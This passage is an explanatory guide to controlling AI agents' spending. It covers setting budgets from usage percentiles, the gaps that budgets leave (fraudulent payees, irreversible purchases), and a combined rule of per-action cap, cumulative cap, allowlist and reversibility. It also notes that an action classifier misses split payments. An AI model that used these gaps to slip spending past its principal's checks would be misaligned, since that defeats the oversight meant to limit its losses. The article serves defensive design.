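Initial budgets are usually based on past use. Anthropic recommends running typical tasks without a task budget, recording how much each one uses, and starting with a budget at the 99th percentile, which covers 99 in 100 of those tasks. Chen and colleagues start from the 95th percentile of normal use, add a margin based on how far such estimates fell short for tasks left out of the calculation, and then add another 2%.

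The percentile determines how many renewal requests honest work will cause. A company that runs 400 tasks a day would get about 20 requests a day at the 95th percentile and about 4 at the 99th. Attention fell over a session in Anthropic's test, so the smaller number is probably better, because someone is more likely to read each request before approving it.

A cap based on past use doesn't account for how much the principal can afford to lose. If 99 in 100 research tasks cost less than $40 and the company can bear a $40 loss on any of them, $40 is a sensible cap. If a procurement task normally needs $80,000, any cap high enough for the agent to finish also allows a large loss. The company should then divide the task or have a person approve the large payments. It also needs to measure use before anything goes wrong, because an agent that has been stuck in a loop for a month will inflate the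 usage figures used to set its cap.

### What a budget cannot catch

A budget of 250 allows a payment of 200 to a fraudster. It also allows the agent to buy the wrong part from the right supplier, or to send one email that reveals a trade secret, if each email counts as one unit. The ledger would be correct in every case, because a running total measures only how much the agent has spent or sent, and the harm depends on what each action does.

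A list of allowed payees stops payments to strangers. It should contain account numbers as well as names, because fraudsters often impersonate a known supplier and announce new bank details. The list can't stop an approved supplier from sending a false invoice.

A human approver can catch some of what remains, but only if they spot it. Blackburn and colleagues state that their protocol does not prevent fraud when someone deceives a properly authorised approver about a payment's purpose or recipient, or about the legitimacy of an invoice. The digest proves that the company made exactly the payment the approver saw, even if the approver was wrong to agree to it.

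### A rule that combines four checks

These gaps call for several checks at once. An agent may act alone only if:

- the action is no larger than a per-action cap *L*
- the total spent and reserved, plus the new charge, stays within the cumulative cap *B*
- the recipient is on an allowed list
- the principal can undo the action

If any check fails, the agent asks for approval of that one action, and the request states which check failed.

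Suppose an office agent has a cap of 100 per payment and 500 a week, shared with all its sub-agents. A manager answers every request, and approved payments don't count toward the weekly 500. The table shows which rules would make the agent ask:

| Payment | Threshold of 100 alone | Budget of 500 alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: paper, 80 | No | No | No |
| Tuesday: four chairs at 95 each, paid for separately | No | No | No |
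| Wednesday: ink, 60 | No | Yes, total would be 520 | Yes, total would be 520 |
| Thursday: false invoice from an unknown firm, 40 | No | No | Yes, not on the list |
| Friday: non-refundable ticket, 30 | No | Yes, total would be 530 | Yes, can't be undone |
| Friday: desk, 450 | Yes, above 100 | Yes, total would be 950 | Yes, above 100 |

The threshold alone produces one request, the budget alone three and the combined rule four. The manager sees the false invoice only under the combined rule. The manager still has to recognise it as false, but four requests a week, each with a stated reason, are few enough to leave time for checking them.

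The chairs came to 380 and passed all three rules, so the combined rule still leaves up to 500 a week at risk in refundable purchases from known suppliers.

Any of the four settings can also be wrong. A list of 3,000 suppliers excludes almost no one, and a purchase with a one-day refund window is reversible only if somebody checks it within that day. A per-action cap is useful mainly when it is well below the cumulative cap. If both are 500, the per-action cap has no effect.

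### When a threshold alone is enough

A per-action threshold has advantages over a cumulative budget. The software only has to compare two numbers, so it doesn't need to keep an accurate ledger or handle races between simultaneous payments. Nobody has to choose a scope or reset time, and one faulty agent can't use up the others' allowance. Each approval request also concerns a specific action, which a person can judge more easily than a budget renewal.

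Some principals might keep the threshold and replace the tired approver with a classifier. Anthropic's results suggest that this would catch more dangerous commands than manual prompts do, but it would not reliably catch ten payments of 100. According to Anthropic, the classifier can read the session's earlier tool calls, so it might detect a suspicious series, but it checks each action against written criteria and keeps no running total. It also has no access to payments from other sessions.

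A per-action threshold is safe when something else limits the number of actions. Suppose an agent pays twelve fixed suppliers, the payment system accepts one invoice a month from each, and any invoice above 100 needs approval. The agent can then pay at most 1,200 a month without asking. But the limit of twelve invoices is itself a quota, so the payment system already enforces a cumulative budget for the principal.
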